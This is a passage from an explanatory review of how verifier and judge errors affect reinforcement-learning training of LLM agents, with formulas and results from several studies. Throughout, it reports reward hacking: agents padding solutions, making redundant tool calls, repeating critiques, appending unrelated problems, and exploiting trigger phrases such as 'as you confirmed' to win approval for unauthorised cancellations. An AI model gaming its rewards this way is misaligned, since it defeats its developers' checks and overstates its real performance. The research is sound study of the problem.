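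In the comparison with reference matching described earlier, He and colleagues used two judges. A model with 4 billion parameters gave an average reward above 0.7, while GPT-5-mini gave about 0.5. Yet agents trained with the smaller model's rewards succeeded on 36.6% of tasks, and those trained with GPT-5-mini's on 36.8%. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, so a judge that is equally lenient towards every action does little harm.

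The model judge's bigger advantage was that training could also include failed runs. With them, the smaller agent's success rate on the WebVoyager benchmark reached 42.4%, compared with 34.7% for reference matching, though matching did slightly better on one of the three benchmarks (29.9% against 28.8%).

He and colleagues argue that a judge's errors do less harm in training than in selecting actions. One wrong preference during selection determines the agent's next action, whereas each training update combines verdicts on many pages and actions, so isolated errors partly cancel. Two differently calibrated judges gave similar results, which fits this argument. But the researchers did not test the same judge in both roles, and averaging can't remove errors that consistently favour the same behaviour.

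### The noise formula

Gupta and Joshi describe a simple model of what a verifier's errors do to training. Let m be the share of bad actions that the verifier rewards and f the share of acceptable actions that it rejects. On average, an acceptable action earns 1 − f and a bad one earns m. The difference is the signal that training can use:

J = (1 − f) − m = 1 − m − f

One cited language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to maths problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Its J, the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones, was therefore 0.502. If an action verifier had the same error rates and 40% of an agent's proposed actions were acceptable, about 62% of the actions it accepted would be acceptable.

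| | Perfect verifier | Noisy verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, acceptable action | 1 | 0.838 |
| Average reward, bad action | 0 | 0.336 |
| Average reward, all actions | 0.4 | 0.537 |
| Acceptable action compared with average | +0.600 | +0.301 |
| Bad action compared with average | −0.400 | −0.201 |

The last two rows both shrink to 50.2% of their original size but keep their signs, so the agent still learns the right behaviour, at about half the speed. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes this factor somewhat. If J is zero, as it is for a verifier that approves or rejects everything, the agent learns nothing. If J is negative, training favours bad actions.

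Some models can tolerate a lot of random noise in their rewards. In one study in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of maths questions, which gives J = 0.2, and the model's final score was 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. But J alone does not predict the result. A different model collapsed when they reversed only 30% of the rewards, and in code generation, accepting bad work did more damage than rejecting good work at the same value of J.

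The formula assumes that a verifier's errors depend only on whether the action is good or bad. This assumption fails if, for example, the verifier approves any cancellation when the agent's message includes the words "as you confirmed". In the example above, an unauthorised cancellation with this phrase would always get a reward of 1, which is 0.463 above average. A typical acceptable action is only 0.301 above average, so training would reinforce these unauthorised cancellations more strongly than acceptable actions. The phrase may be so rare at first that it barely affects the verifier's measured error rates.

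Gupta and Joshi report an experiment of this kind on arithmetic problems. When the verifier wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. The model did not learn a trick that worked only half the time. An agent also can't learn a trick it never happens to try. The number of errors a verifier makes can therefore matter less than whether the agent can reproduce them.

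Occasionally using a more reliable verifier only partly helps. In the same experiments, the researchers switched to a perfect verifier at regular intervals. Doing this every ten training steps was enough to turn a permanent plateau into a delay. To prevent a collapse, they had to switch every two steps, and even then the model kept producing the trick.

### Higher step scores without more success

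Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, measured this problem in a 9-billion-parameter agent they trained to edit film trailers with a command line and eight media tools. Depending on the task, the outcome score came from a comparison with the real trailer, a model's judgment of the result, or both. A separate model scored each step.

With λ fixed at 0.5, the step scores at first helped the agent use its tools better and look at the footage more often. Later, it reasoned at excessive length and made redundant tool calls. Its step scores kept rising while its outcome scores and the share of tasks it completed fell. By the end, it did worse on three of the four task types than an agent trained on outcomes alone.

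To remedy this, the researchers used the step scores only early in training. They kept the weight λ at 0.5 for the first 20 of 50 updates and reduced it to zero by update 30. The final agent's overall score was 0.447, compared with 0.413 for training on outcomes alone and 0.284 for the untrained model. Most of the gain came from the longest type of task, which involved sound and transitions. On those tasks, the agent scored 0.201 when trained on outcomes alone, 0.239 with the fixed weight and 0.293 with the reduced weight. The test tasks came from only six films.

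There is little other evidence on tool-using agents. Gupta and Joshi searched for work published up to September 2026 and found audits of the checks used for such agents, but no study of how errors in those checks affect training. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes how a coding agent could learn to exploit a model judge that rewards repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, by rerunning the same test command several times. The paper adds coded checks for repeated and empty commands. These checks can only lower the score, so the agent can't earn extra reward by satisfying them.

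Research on mathematical reasoning offers more examples. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tested several rewards, including one that combined step verdicts with a verdict on the whole solution:

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × (1 if the verifier accepts the solution, otherwise 0)

A rejected solution with three correct steps out of four earns 0.30. If the model adds 16 trivial but correct steps, the same wrong solution earns 0.38. This matters most on hard problems, because if every attempt fails, padding may be the main difference between them. Rahman and colleagues saw some models pad their solutions this way and others squeeze everything into one step. One model appended a different problem to its response and earned full reward while its real accuracy was close to zero. They prevent this by giving no reward unless the response contains exactly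 one final answer with no text after it.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites several other studies that found padded or extremely short solutions with no gain in accuracy. Redundant tool calls look like the agent's version of padding, although Zhao and colleagues' agent also had a longer and more complicated task.

*Stop Summation* (2025) traces some of these failures to adding up step scores. In its experiments, steps that only discussed a problem scored higher than attempts to solve it, so the model learned to discuss problems without solving them. The paper proposes basing credit on the lowest step score instead. For example, if three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, their sum is 2.0 and their minimum is 0.2. Padding the response with ten more steps at 0.9 would raise the sum to 11.0 but leave the minimum unchanged.

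Repetition can also inflate scores from a judge that compares text. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model being trained to write critiques repeated identical critiques, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then instructed the judge to check for repeated arguments before scoring.

The danger is greatest when training uses only step scores and ignores the outcome. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a small model's accuracy on school-level maths problems fell from 71% to 31% after it was trained only on a process reward model's scores. Using the process reward model only when every attempt had failed avoided this drop. In another study, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when researchers reworded the trained model's responses, which means that much of what the model had learned was style.

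### Scores from a solver or an expert

Step scores are harder to exploit if they come from a solver, a program that can solve the task. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three puzzle games. An action earns +1 if the solver rates it among the best available, 0 if it is legal but not among the best, and −1 if it is illegal. At each step, the model proposes four actions and the system carries out one with the highest score. The scores therefore affect both action selection and training, but the model plays without the solver in the final test.

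Average success was higher than with outcome training in all three games: 28% versus 12% in Sokoban, 81% versus 29% in Sudoku, and 33% versus 4% in Minesweeper.

Yuan and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm from an imperfect verifier. Let g be the training update with a perfect yes-or-no verifier and ĝ the update with a flawed one. Let ε be the share of the agent's proposed actions on which the two verifiers disagree, and G the largest effect that any single action can have on the update. Then

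‖ĝ − g‖ ≤ G × ε

A verifier that is wrong on 5% of actions can therefore shift the update by at most 5% of G. The proof assumes a fixed set of situations and leaves out several parts of the training method. ε is measured on the actions the agent currently proposes, so the limit loosens if the agent learns to propose actions the verifier misjudges. The shift can come close to the limit when all the mistakes push the model in the same direction, as they would if the agent could learn a trick that fools the verifier.

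In a test on Sokoban, the researchers randomly swapped the +1 and 0 rewards for legal actions. Success fell from 28.4% to 14.6% when they swapped 20% of the rewards and to 16.8% when they swapped 40%. Scores varied too much between evaluation runs to rank these two results. Even random errors sharply reduced success here, perhaps partly because the same verdicts also decided which action the system carried out.

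Customer service has no such solver, so Yuan and colleagues used a stronger model to approximate one. They trained Qwen3-8B on airline and retail tasks from τ²-Bench. At each step, DeepSeek V4 Flash suggested three reference actions, and the agent earned +1 if its action matched any of them. The table shows average success on tasks the agent had not trained on.

| Tasks | Before training | Outcome reward | Expert's step reward |
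|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (23) | 26.1% | 34.8% | 46.4% |
| Retail (53) | 41.5% | 43.4% | 55.3% |
| Telecom (114) | 20.2% | 13.5% | 22.5% |

The gains in airline and retail are substantial, although the airline figures come from only 69 runs per method. In telecom, a domain not used in training, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts fell from 7.0% to 4.4%.

The expert also had access to the customer's hidden instructions, the scoring criteria and the reference solution, which an ordinary verifier lacks. A company could provide similar information for simulated customers, but not for live ones. The researchers kept only training tasks that the expert solved in all four of its attempts. Yuan and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it needs a reliable solver.

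### Keeping only steps that changed the result

Another approach uses the verifier to find likely mistakes and then tests each one against the outcome. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, start with runs in which the agent failed:

1. At each step, a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposes five alternative actions.
2. The same model scores the original action and the alternatives from 0 to 1.
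3. If the original scores low (below 0.45) and an alternative scores high (above 0.65), the system replaces the original with that alternative.
4. The original agent continues from there to the end of the task.
5. If it now gets the right answer, the system keeps the two actions as a training pair, with the alternative marked as better.

The agent carries out the rest of the task itself, so the method keeps only alternatives that the agent can follow up. The researchers tested the trained agents on 103 research questions from GAIA. Before this training, the agent answered 35.9% correctly.

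| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and outcome test | 671 | 49.5% |
| Outcome test only | 1,967 | 48.5% |
| Scores only | 4,126 | 43.6% |

The outcome test added about six correct answers while using a sixth as many pairs. The scores hardly affected the final result. They mainly showed where to look, which reduced the number of pairs needed by about two-thirds. Preparing data with the complete method took about 19% more tokens than scoring every step without the outcome test.

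A successful continuation doesn't prove that the original action caused the failure, because the agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway. If it had a 20% chance of success whichever action it took, testing five alternatives would produce at least one success 67% of the time. Repeating the original action would show how often the agent succeeds without changing it. The method also depends on a correct outcome check, since a check that wrongly passes a failed attempt could lead it to recommend a useless alternative.

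On GAIA's easiest questions, Li, Zeng and colleagues also used the same judge both to train an agent and to choose its actions. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, the agent answered 61.5% correctly after training with the judge's verdicts and the outcome test, and 56.2% when the judge instead chose among five actions at each step. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the figures were 53.3% and 48.7%. Training did better by only about two questions with each judge, and it alone used outcomes to correct the judge's mistakes.

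To use this method, an airline would need a copy of its booking system, simulated customers and tasks with known answers.
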